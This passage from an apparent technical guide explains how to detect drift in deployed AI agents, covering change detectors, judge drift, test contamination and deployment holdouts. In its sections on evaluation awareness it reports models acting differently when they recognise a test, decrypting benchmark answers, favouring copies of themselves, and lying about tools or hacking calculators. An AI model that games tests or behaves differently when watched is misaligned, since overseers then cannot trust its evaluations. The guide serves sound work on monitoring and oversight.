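Their method calculates an upper limit for the risk before deployment and a lower limit for the average risk since deployment, using a confidence sequence for the lower limit. It raises an alarm when the lower limit is above the upper limit plus the tolerance. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. With 1,000 pre-deployment observations, the uncertainty in their simulations was about 2.5 points. A manufacturer with a similar sample, an old rate of 10% and a tolerance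 of 5 points would therefore get an alarm only once the lower limit passed about 17.5%.

The researchers tested the method on an image classifier for handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10%. Of three distortions, only shifting the digits' position consistently raised an alarm, though it arguably looks the mildest to a human. Someone judging by appearance would probably have worried about the wrong distortion. Someone monitoring a purchasing agent could make the same mistake if the tone of its messages to suppliers changed noticeably while its conduct stayed the same.

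The method assumes that the loss has a fixed minimum and maximum, that the observations are independent, and that the true outcomes become known, possibly after a delay. It allows the distribution to change after deployment. Its main weakness is lag, because it tracks the average risk since deployment. If defections rise to 20% after 1,000 interactions at 10%, the average reaches 15% only after another 1,000. Starting a new test at every step removes this lag, but the guarantee then applies to the average time until a false alarm (the average run length), as with e-detectors.

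### Monitoring when outcomes are missing

The manufacturer may not learn for months whether the agent kept a promise about next quarter's orders. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing outcomes with predictions. The method trains a second model to estimate the monitored model's error on each case, then uses cases with known outcomes to choose a cutoff above which an estimate counts as high. In deployment, it tracks the share of cases above the cutoff and raises an alarm if that share increases too much.

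The second model can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most bad cases above most good ones. On four public datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. They still identified 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, and usually less than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false positives.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that, on average over time, the share of cases wrongly flagged is no higher in deployment than before it. Nobody can check this assumption without outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, but they don't claim that the assumption always holds.

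The method can also miss changes in how the agent responds to the same market. It predicts errors from the features of each case, such as the size of an order or the scarcity of a part. If a vendor's update makes the agent break promises in easy situations, those features stay the same, and so do the predictions. The method is better suited to detecting when the market becomes harder.

Collecting a few true outcomes avoids both problems. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. Suppose a judge model reads 2,000 interactions and labels 14% of them as defections. The manufacturer investigates another 100 at random and finds 12 defections, while the judge finds 16 in the same 100. The judge overestimates by 4 percentage points, so the corrected rate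 is 14 − 4 = 10%.

This correction keeps the estimate unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as the checked cases come from the same distribution as the rest. An inaccurate judge makes the estimate noisier, which delays the alarm, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The manufacturer has to keep checking some interactions in every period because the judge's errors can change.

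### Choosing what to monitor in a language model

A detector can only respond to changes in what the user measures. Şenol tested whether common measures of answer quality would reveal failure in 100-turn conversations where models had to track a budget, an inventory or similar records. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same question several times, the similarity of its written reasoning rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation, but its final answers agreed less often. A user who monitored only the similarity of the reasoning could have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

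The study used models well behind the current frontier and tested them on tracking numbers rather than keeping promises. But one problem it found could affect any monitor: accuracy began to fall in the first few turns, before the detectors had enough data to establish what was normal. The manufacturer should therefore take its baseline from a period when it has independent evidence that the agent is behaving well.

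It is hard to choose a measure in advance without knowing what will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the measure vary during monitoring. Before each new text arrives, a program uses the earlier texts to choose a feature predicted to be more common after a change, such as "apologizes for a missed date", which a language model might suggest. The return on the bet is the new text's score on that feature minus the feature's average score in a calibration set of texts from before monitoring began.

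The program can change features any number of times because it always chooses them before seeing the next text. Its choice must also not depend on the calibration set. The guarantee on average run length is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, but 30 texts were enough for good control in the experiments. On three real streams of text or images, including notes from an AI system that writes up medical visits, adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones. Adaptive monitors also respond to harmless changes, so an alarm would indicate that the agent's messages had changed, and the manufacturer would still have to check whether the agent was keeping its promises.

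### Dependence between interactions

The e-process above treats each interaction as independent, but a single dispute with a supplier might lead to five defections in a row. That would multiply the stake by 2⁵ = 32 and raise an alarm immediately. If defections were independent and happened 10% of the time, the chance that any given five interactions were all defections would be only 1 in 100,000.

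*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows how badly dependence can affect a monitor. The monitor was tested on systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic and kept adjusting to new data. It should have raised a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, but it raised at least one alarm in all 135. Some of these alarms might reflect real changes in the data. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, where the forecasting system was the only source of dependence. On independent scores, it raised alarms in at most one of 60 runs.

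E-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitor on data without drift before relying on its guarantee. The manufacturer could replay stable periods from its log and count the alarms. If 12 periods pass without an alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 22%. Showing that it is probably below 5% takes 59 such periods.

Another remedy is to treat a whole sequence of dependent events as one observation. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect when an agent is about to fail at a task. A second model scores each of the agent's steps, and the method turns the scores into a running measure of evidence that the task will fail. It records the measure's peak in each of a set of past successful tasks and sets the alarm threshold near the top of those peaks. The steps within a task can depend on each other in any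 way, but the tasks must be independent. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 successful tasks. The manufacturer could similarly treat its full history with each supplier as one observation.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests modeling the dependence directly. The monitor would then look for a change in how the agent behaves given what has happened so far, instead of a change in how often it defects overall. For example, if the agent usually defects after a late delivery, the manufacturer would compare how often it defects after late deliveries in March and in October, so a run of late deliveries would not raise an alarm by itself. This requires a good model of how past events affect behavior, and errors in that model can also cause false alarms.

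### Rare behaviors

Changes in rare behaviors take much longer to detect because most interactions contain almost no information about those behaviors. If the agent secretly breaks a written contract in 0.1% of interactions and the rate doubles to 0.2%, the CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000 takes about 18,000 interactions to detect the change, compared with 156 for the rise from 10% to 20%. Even after 300 interactions without a breach, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

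One remedy is to look only for large increases. A CUSUM tuned to detect a tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, needs about 490 interactions. Another is to pool data from many agents or conversations. In simulations, Şenol tested whether detectors could catch drops in accuracy from 80% within 33 turns. With a single conversation, a drop had to be about 50 percentage points for the detectors to have an 80% chance of catching it. Pooling six conversations reduced the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

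A vendor with 1,000 similar purchasing agents could collect 18,000 interactions after only 18 per agent. The manufacturer can't do this alone, and pooling works only if the agents change together. If one customer's new instructions cause its agent to break contracts, data from the other 999 agents will mask the change. Tests that tempt the agent to break its word can produce more defections in less time, but they are useful only if those defections predict real ones.

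### Slow drift

Detectors that update their baseline can adapt to slow drift instead of detecting it. The running average in the Page-Hinkley test rises as defections become more frequent. ADWIN drops its oldest data each time it finds a difference, so it compares later interactions with a baseline that has already drifted.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar weakness in conformal test martingales, a type of betting method that checks whether new data look like the data so far. These methods consistently detected only sharp changes, and they responded in much the same way to slow changes whether or not they hurt accuracy. The evidence for a change could even shrink over time as the new behavior became normal.

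As with identity checks, the remedy is a fixed baseline, which could be the rate in March or an absolute limit, such as 15% defections. The manufacturer should also avoid averaging over the whole period since deployment, because if the rate rises steadily from 10% to 20% over ten months, the average at the end is only 15%. A Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector with its baseline fixed at 10% works better because some of its bets started recently and therefore exclude the months when the rate was low.

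Monitoring against a fixed baseline will eventually trigger alarms for changes that the manufacturer has already accepted, such as a new policy of ending contracts sooner. The manufacturer can then set a new baseline, but it should do so deliberately and keep the old one on record. Otherwise, a series of small, reasonable updates to the baseline could let defections double without any alarm.

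## How can a change in the agent be told apart from a change in the test?

Instrument drift can lower the purchasing agent's score even when the agent is no less cooperative than before. This can happen in three ways. The judge model's provider may update it to a version that scores the same conduct more strictly. The test items may have entered a new model's training data, so that the model repeats behavior it has read about. A new model may also recognize the items as a test and act differently. In the last two cases the model has changed, but its readiness to keep agreements may be the same as before.

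### Examples with fixed human labels

Suppose the manufacturer uses a judge to score whether the agent honored the spirit of its agreements with suppliers. If the average score drops, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, describes a way to find out which:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The judge scores them too, and the average gap between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline.
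2. During monitoring, the current judge scores new items as usual. At regular intervals it also re-scores one anchor, drawn at random.
3. One e-process (the running measure of evidence that can be checked at any time) tracks the scores of new items. A second one tracks whether the gap on the anchors has moved away from the baseline.

Suppose people scored a saved transcript 0.75 and the judge scored it 0.80, a gap of 0.05. If the judge scores the same transcript 0.68 in October, the gap becomes −0.07. The agent can't have caused this, because the transcript was finished in March and neither it nor the human score has changed since. Either the judge has changed or the difference is due to chance.

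A guard-window rule turns the two alarms into a verdict. The verdict is "none" if neither e-process raises an alarm. It is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes alone, before the main alarm, or no more than W items after it. It is "system", which here means the agent, if the main alarm comes with no anchor alarm before it or within W items after it.

The rule needs the waiting period because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items, so both e-processes can detect the change. If the one on the anchors does so more than W items after the other, the manufacturer will blame an agent that hasn't changed. Li tested this by making the judge artificially harsher. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five items, the verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 items, it was "system" in 48 of the 60. The slower anchors did detect the change,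 but about 300 items too late.

### How well the anchors worked

The main experiments used answers from AI assistants that people had rated on five qualities, such as helpfulness. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. The table shows the verdicts when the judge's instructions became stricter, with 200 anchors and a guard window of 300 items. The new instructions told the judge to give the top grade only to flawless work and to choose the lower grade when in doubt.

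| What changed | Verdict "none" | Verdict "system" | Verdict "judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| The system | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| The judge | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

Li counts 110 of the 120 runs with a changed judge as correct (57 + 53). With a shorter window of 50 items, 91 were correct. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the stricter instructions lowered scores further, so the anchors triggered the alarm sooner and all 120 verdicts were correct. The method was less reliable at detecting a real decline in the system, which it missed in 17 of 60 runs on the first dataset and two of 60 on the second.

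In one experiment, the judge's version also changed, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five qualities and barely moved on the fifth. The anchors detected this change in 60 of 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. None of these runs ended in a "system" verdict, but there was almost no chance of one, because the main monitor responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. The stricter instructions are a better test of whether the method correctly attributes a change to the judge or the system.

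Small changes in a judge take many anchors to detect. With 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 items, the method detected the version change in only 7% of runs. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on a rolling window of anchor scores raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams, although it looks faster. The Page-Hinkley test kept false alarms to 8% after careful tuning, but detected the version change in only 8% of runs.

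A manufacturer that tests its agent twice a year can have the judge re-score all 200 anchors each time and compare the two sets of scores anchor by anchor, so it doesn't need a second e-process.

### When the agent and the judge change together

If both alarms come within the window, the verdict is "judge" even if the agent has also changed, so a "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a change in the agent. Under this rule, 53 of the runs in which both the judge and the agent changed count as correct, although the verdict doesn't indicate the agent's decline. Li chose the rule on the grounds that the scores of new items can't be trusted once the judge has changed.

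If the manufacturer has kept the March transcripts, it can re-score them with the new judge to estimate how much of the drop comes from the judge and how much from the agent. Suppose the March transcripts averaged 70 points with the old judge and 62 with the new one, and the October transcripts average 60 with the new judge. Of the 10-point raw drop, 8 points come from the judge and 2 from the agent. This works as long as the new judge's biases affect both sets of transcripts equally and therefore cancel. A bias against the new agent's writing style, for example, would not cancel.

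Anchors have the same weakness. An unchanged judge may score an unfamiliar style of negotiation too harshly, and checking it on old transcripts would not reveal the problem. The labels can also become outdated. If the manufacturer decides that one week's notice to a supplier is now enough, a judge using the new rule will disagree with the old labels, and someone will have to relabel the anchors. And because the method pools all the anchors, it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one kind of case, such as disputes over late deliveries.

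### Games the model has read about

Re-scoring old transcripts doesn't help if the model has learned the test. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this problem for published experiments. The scientific literature is probably in the training data, so a model that behaves like the participants in a famous experiment may just be reproducing the published result.

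The problem is acute for questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires about personality and values. The models could generally identify which trait each item measures and score the answers, and they could give answers that produced a score the researchers requested.

The best evidence on games comes from changing the payoffs so that the familiar behavior no longer benefits the player. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight models. One of the games was the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that Affonso used. In the altered version, cooperating earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds of this version, but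 it defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is the textbook move in the original game, but here it only lowered the model's score. Three of the ten models with usable data defected in final rounds without any incentive to do so.

Another was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models had its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which puts its threshold roughly where people's is in the original game.

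A model that doesn't follow the payoffs isn't always following memory, though. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40, so it seems not to have responded to the situation at all. Asking the models whether they recognized the games didn't help, because their answers predicted none of their behavior. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf compared them at a single time. The study therefore shows that familiar games can distort a score, but not how much of the difference between two versions of a frontier model comes from this distortion.

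An agent with web access can get a benchmark's answers without having trained on its items. Answers to search benchmarks leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases in which the model worked out which search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Tests the model recognizes

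A model may recognize that an item is a test even if it has never seen the item before. This can distort comparisons over time because versions seem to differ in how often they recognize tests and in how they react.

Models are recognizing tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, the company's reviewers linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the older Claude Opus 5. These figures come secondhand from cheema (2026), who objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't report how much, or in which direction, the recognition changed behavior. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*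 that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months.

Two adjacent versions can also react very differently to the same cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and admittedly tentative experiment that gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Without the line, a tester would measure a 23-point drop in cheating from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2; with it, the drop would be 46 points.

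The wording of that line may matter. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. If this holds for games, the prisoner's dilemma is an awkward choice of test, because a model familiar with the game can infer the test's purpose from the payoffs alone.

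What a prompt says about a test can change how much a model cooperates. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three models in a simulated economy where they chose how to divide tasks and credits between themselves and another model. In one condition, the prompt said that this was an evaluation, that it would be repeated many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then became much less willing to give anything up for the other model, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favor copies of itself over other models. Because the prompt both revealed the test and named the goal, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

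The same experiment shows the risk of using models' statements to correct for test recognition. Even when told they were in an evaluation, GLM 5.3 mentioned this in only 46% of the sampled responses and Fable 5.1 in 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol referred to a test in four of 400 responses across all conditions, yet its behavior changed a great deal. Perrault and Wilder conclude that the rate of stated awareness is a lower limit on the real rate.

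In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), however, six open-weight models gave no sign of recognizing an honesty test in at least 93.9% of their answers, though this figure too covers only what the models wrote. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and other work in which manipulating awareness clearly changed behavior. The effect of awareness seems to depend on the model and the test, so the manufacturer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

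A model's awareness that it is being tested may account for part of an apparent improvement. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more, which brought its results closer to those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

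### Running an archived model as a control

The manufacturer can separate these causes by running an archived copy of the March model alongside the current one. The table lists which comparisons should show a difference if only one thing has changed.

| Comparison | Judge updated | Items known or test recognized | Disposition changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March transcripts, March judge and current judge | Yes | No | No |
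| Archived model on the old items, March and October | Yes | No | No |
| Archived and current model on the old items, same day | No | Yes | Yes |
| Archived and current model on new items, same day | No | No | Yes |

The archived model's weights are fixed, so it can't have learned anything about the items since March. If its score on the old items has moved by more than noise, something in the test setup has changed. If its score has stayed the same, the judge probably hasn't changed, but the current model may still have learned the items or recognize the test. Only the comparison on new items avoids these problems, provided the current model doesn't recognize those items as a test too.

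This control fails when the vendor has withdrawn the old model, which the manufacturer can't prevent. To prepare, the manufacturer can have the March model play a stock of new games while the model is still available, keep the games' wording private, and use the results as a baseline later. The manufacturer can also keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a permanent control. That model can reveal changes in the judge or the test software, but it can't replace the old version of the agent.

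A model used as a control can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and later re-released it with a new safety filter, which passes blocked requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released version scored 54.8% on a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Anyone who used it as a fixed control would have concluded that the benchmark had become harder. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.2 system card that its comparison figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures published at launch. The identity checks for endpoints are therefore worth running on both the control and the agent.

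### New items and common scales

Fresh items can solve the problem of exposure, but a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so a lower October score could reflect the items alone. New items are easy to make for games, because a program can produce any number of payoff tables. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains models on a newly drawn table at every step so that they can't succeed by memory.

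Two sets of questions can rank models in the same order even if one set is harder. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a regularly refreshed benchmark of questions about images, reports that models which did well on the original questions also tended to do well on the new ones, which suggests that rankings carry over. But if every model scored exactly 10 points lower on the new set, the correlation would be perfect, and comparing a March score on the old set with an October score on the new one would still be wrong by 10 points.

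Educational testers deal with this by linking, which puts two forms of a test on one scale. One method uses common items that appear in both forms. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test scores, the probability that an agent gives the cooperative answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the agent's level of cooperativeness and β is how hard it is to get a cooperative answer to the item. Only the difference θ − β matters, so each form can have its own zero point. The common items reveal how far apart the zeros are. If they have an average β of −0.2 on the old form and 0.3 on the new one, the tester subtracts 0.5 from every value on the new form. An agent with a θ of 1.0 in October is then at 0.5 on the March scale.

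Old and new results can become impossible to compare if the tests have no items in common. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes how this happened to the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, when its second version introduced harder questions. The two versions partly shared only one benchmark, which might still connect their results.

The other method has the same agents take both forms. This is rarely practical with students, but models don't get tired. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item, which provides the link. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a reference panel of models to place each new item on the existing scale. The manufacturer could run the old and new games on ten available models in one week and use the average difference as its correction.

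Common items fail as a link when the new model has already been exposed to them, because the method assumes that two equally cooperative agents have the same chance of giving the cooperative answer to an item. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) proposes comparing each item's original wording with a paraphrase. A model that has memorized the item should do better on the original, while one that only has the skill should do equally well on both. Items with a large gap across many models are unsafe as links.

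A panel of models cannot link an old form of a test to a new one if the new form affects the models differently. Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the instructions for the prisoner's dilemma listed the two actions and changed nothing else. Cooperation fell by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama-3.1. Most models are less fragile, and across three games such cosmetic changes made a significant difference in only 8 of 71 comparisons. An average correction would therefore be wrong both for a model that loses 58 points and for one that loses none.

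### The same game in other words

Rewording a well-known game can disguise it without changing the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between investing in a green or a blue project. Both players get 5 points if both choose green and 3 if both choose blue. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue gets 7 and the other gets 2. Every model first passed a quiz on the rules with no wrong answers, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results.

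A model may still recognize a game after its labels are changed. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised simple games such as tic-tac-toe while keeping their structure. Models often named the original game under the milder disguises, but far less often when the rules were presented as a story. The quality of their play fell much less than their recognition did, which is encouraging for tests of skill. In a test of cooperation, however, a story also adds characters and stakes that the model may respond to. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compared neutral, moral and risk-related descriptions of the same payoffs and found significant differences in cooperation between some of them.

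The manufacturer can allow for a constant effect of the wording by running both versions each time and checking whether the gap between them changes. Suppose that in March the agent cooperated in 70% of rounds of the original game and 66% of rounds of the reworded one, and that in October it cooperated in 78% of rounds of the original and 65% of the reworded one. The gap grew from 4 points to 13 because cooperation rose by 8 points in the original game and barely changed in the reworded one. The agent has therefore probably become better at the familiar game rather than more cooperative.

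This comparison takes more games because it involves four scores instead of two. If the scores are independent and equally noisy, the variance doubles, so keeping the same sensitivity takes twice as many games per score, or four times as many in total. With the noise in Affonso's data, detecting a 10-point change in the gap would take about 1,400 games, compared with 350 for a 10-point change in a single score.

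Rewording a test also does little to keep the agent from recognizing it if every version is obviously a test. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on many scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, all variants of three basic situations. It withheld the full results because the model often said in all three situations that it was being tested, and had probably also recognized the test when it didn't say so (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). A purchasing agent given twenty disguised prisoner's dilemmas may also recognize that it is being tested. Scenarios built from the manufacturer's own dealings with suppliers would be harder to recognize as tests, but their payoffs would not be exact, and somebody would have to judge whether the agent kept its word.

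## How is it checked that a score still predicts behavior in deployment?

Even after a tester has ruled out noise, a stricter judge and familiar test items, a score may no longer predict whether the purchasing agent keeps its promises. This can happen even if the average score and the overall rate of kept promises are unchanged. To check whether the score still predicts behavior, the tester needs records from deployment, which are most convincing if the tester made a prediction before seeing them.

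### A time-lagged holdout, step by step

A time-lagged holdout is outcome data from after the test date, which the tester keeps aside to check predictions fixed beforehand. A vendor with many purchasing agents could set one up as follows:

1. On March 1, the vendor runs the battery on every agent and stores each score with the model version, instructions and settings that produced it.
2. It writes down a prediction for each score. Based on earlier records, it might predict that high scorers will keep 90% of their agreements and low scorers 50%.
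3. It defines the outcome: what counts as an agreement, how far an order can fall short before the promise is broken, and who judges doubtful cases.
4. It chooses the periods to check, such as April to June, July to September, and October to December.
5. After each period, it compares the share of agreements kept at each score with the prediction.
6. In June and September, it runs the battery again and starts a new round with the new scores, while the March round continues.

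The comparison in step 5 can fail in two ways. If high scorers keep 80% and low scorers 40%, the forecasts are 10 points too high, but the score still separates reliable agents from unreliable ones. If both groups keep 70%, the score no longer helps to choose between agents.

If the March scores predict behavior poorly in the last quarter of the year, the agents may have drifted since March, or the score may no longer mean what it did. The new rounds in step 6 help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows hypothetical results for each case, as the gap in percentage points between the shares of agreements that high and low scorers kept from October to December.

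| Battery run in | Gap if the agents have drifted | Gap if the link has weakened |
|---|---|---|
| March | 15 | 15 |
| June | 27 | 15 |
| September | 39 | 15 |

If the agents have drifted, the September scores still work, so re-measurement is enough. If the link has weakened, even fresh scores predict poorly.

The outcome definition in step 3 also has to cover technical failures, such as an agent not placing a promised order because the ordering system was down. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that only an agent's logs show how and why it got its results. The vendor should therefore keep the logs. It should also decide in March whether a technical failure counts as a broken promise, because in December it may be tempted to choose the rule that makes its prediction look better.

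### Why a random split hides change

Machine-learning researchers often test a prediction on a random share of their data that they set aside. The vendor could do this with a year of records, learning the relation between score and behavior from a random half and testing it on the other half. This checks whether the relation appeared in the first half only by chance, but it can't reveal that the relation has changed, because both halves come from the same months.

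Suppose the gap between high and low scorers was 40 points for nine months and zero for the last three. If each month has the same number of agreements and the data is split in half at random, both halves show a gap of about 30 points. The score then passes the check even though it no longer predicted behavior in the last three months. Fitting on the first nine months and testing on the last three would reveal the problem.

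Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that tests of AI agents be judged by how well their rankings predict rankings on new cases. They consider a random split the weakest version of this check, because a pass is uninformative, although a failure counts heavily against the test. A stronger version ranks agents on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The manufacturer could similarly check whether a test validated with steel suppliers also works with electronics suppliers. This would show whether the test's validity depends on the setting, but detecting a change over time would still require later data.

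Even within one contest, rankings on public scores can fail to match rankings on hidden scores. Patel and colleagues cite a 149-team competition in which agents for industrial maintenance received both kinds of score. In the planning track, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, which rules out a strong link but little else.

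### Outcomes that arrive late

Broken promises are often discovered sooner than kept ones, so early figures understate how often agents keep their promises. Suppose a vendor's agents make 100 promises in March to order the same volume next quarter, and keep 80 of them. Suppliers complain about a broken promise within a month, but the vendor can confirm a kept one only at the end of the next quarter, so at the end of April the record contains 20 broken promises and no kept ones.

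The vendor can avoid this bias by grouping promises by the month the agents made them and classifying each one at the same age, for example after 120 days. It leaves out younger promises. The newest result therefore always covers promises made four months earlier, which is one reason to monitor the agent's behavior in the meantime.

A shortage of outcomes can also look like concept drift. The fewer settled promises each agent has, the more its observed rate depends on luck, and luck weakens the correlation with the score. If the score correlates at R with an agent's long-run rate, and two promises by the same agent correlate at ρ, then with k promises per agent the expected correlation is about

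r = R × √(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With R = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the correlation is 0.50 with 21 promises per agent and 0.30 with three. A vendor that compares a finished wave from spring with a half-finished one from autumn could therefore measure a large drop in validity even though nothing has changed. It should compare waves with similar numbers of promises per agent, or correct for the difference in number.

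A long wait also makes the model more likely to change before the outcomes arrive. If an identity check raises an alarm in May, the vendor should analyze promises made before the alarm separately from those made after it, because the March score describes only the agent that was tested.

### Agents that never reach deployment

If the vendor deploys only agents that pass the test, it has no deployment data on those that fail. It can check whether the agents that passed keep 90% of their agreements, but not whether the others would have kept fewer.

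If the high scorers' rate falls from 90% to 70%, the deployed agents' records can't show whether the test is still useful for choosing an agent. The market may have become harder for every agent, so that low scorers would now keep only 30%, and the test would be as useful as before. Or low scorers might now keep 70% too, and the test would have lost all its value.

Selection also weakens the correlation between score and behavior among the agents that remain, because their scores are more alike. If scores and behavior follow a bell-shaped joint distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation among the top half of scorers is only 0.33. A vendor that started by deploying every agent and later introduced a pass mark could mistake the drop for concept drift. Comparing rates of the behavior at each score avoids this mistake for the scores that still occur.

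The best remedy is to deploy a few randomly chosen low scorers where a broken promise would cost little. If the vendor had 500 low scorers and let 50 of them handle small orders, each would represent ten. If 25 of the 50 kept their agreements, the estimate for the whole group would be 50%, with a 95% interval of about 14 points either way. The estimate applies to small orders, and agents may behave differently when more money is at stake.

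If customers switch off agents that break promises, selection continues after deployment, and the agents still running in December will be unusually reliable whatever their scores. The vendor should count the promises made by every agent it deployed in March, including those no longer running.

When deploying low scorers is too risky, the vendor can replay past deals instead. It gives the agent the messages from a real negotiation up to some point and records what the agent would do next, without sending anything to the supplier. Developers face the same problem with every unreleased model, because it has no deployment record.

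### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The closest large example of a time-lagged holdout for AI models is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). To forecast how unreleased models would behave, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, deleted the last answer from each, and had the new model write another. A judge model labeled the new answers for misbehavior, and the share of bad answers was the forecast. After release, the same judge labeled real conversations with the new model.

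The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, excluding business customers. The forecasts covered the last three models, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze forecasts for 20 categories of misbehavior and checked them against conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. This window could be short because a judge can label an answer as soon as the model has written it.

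The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

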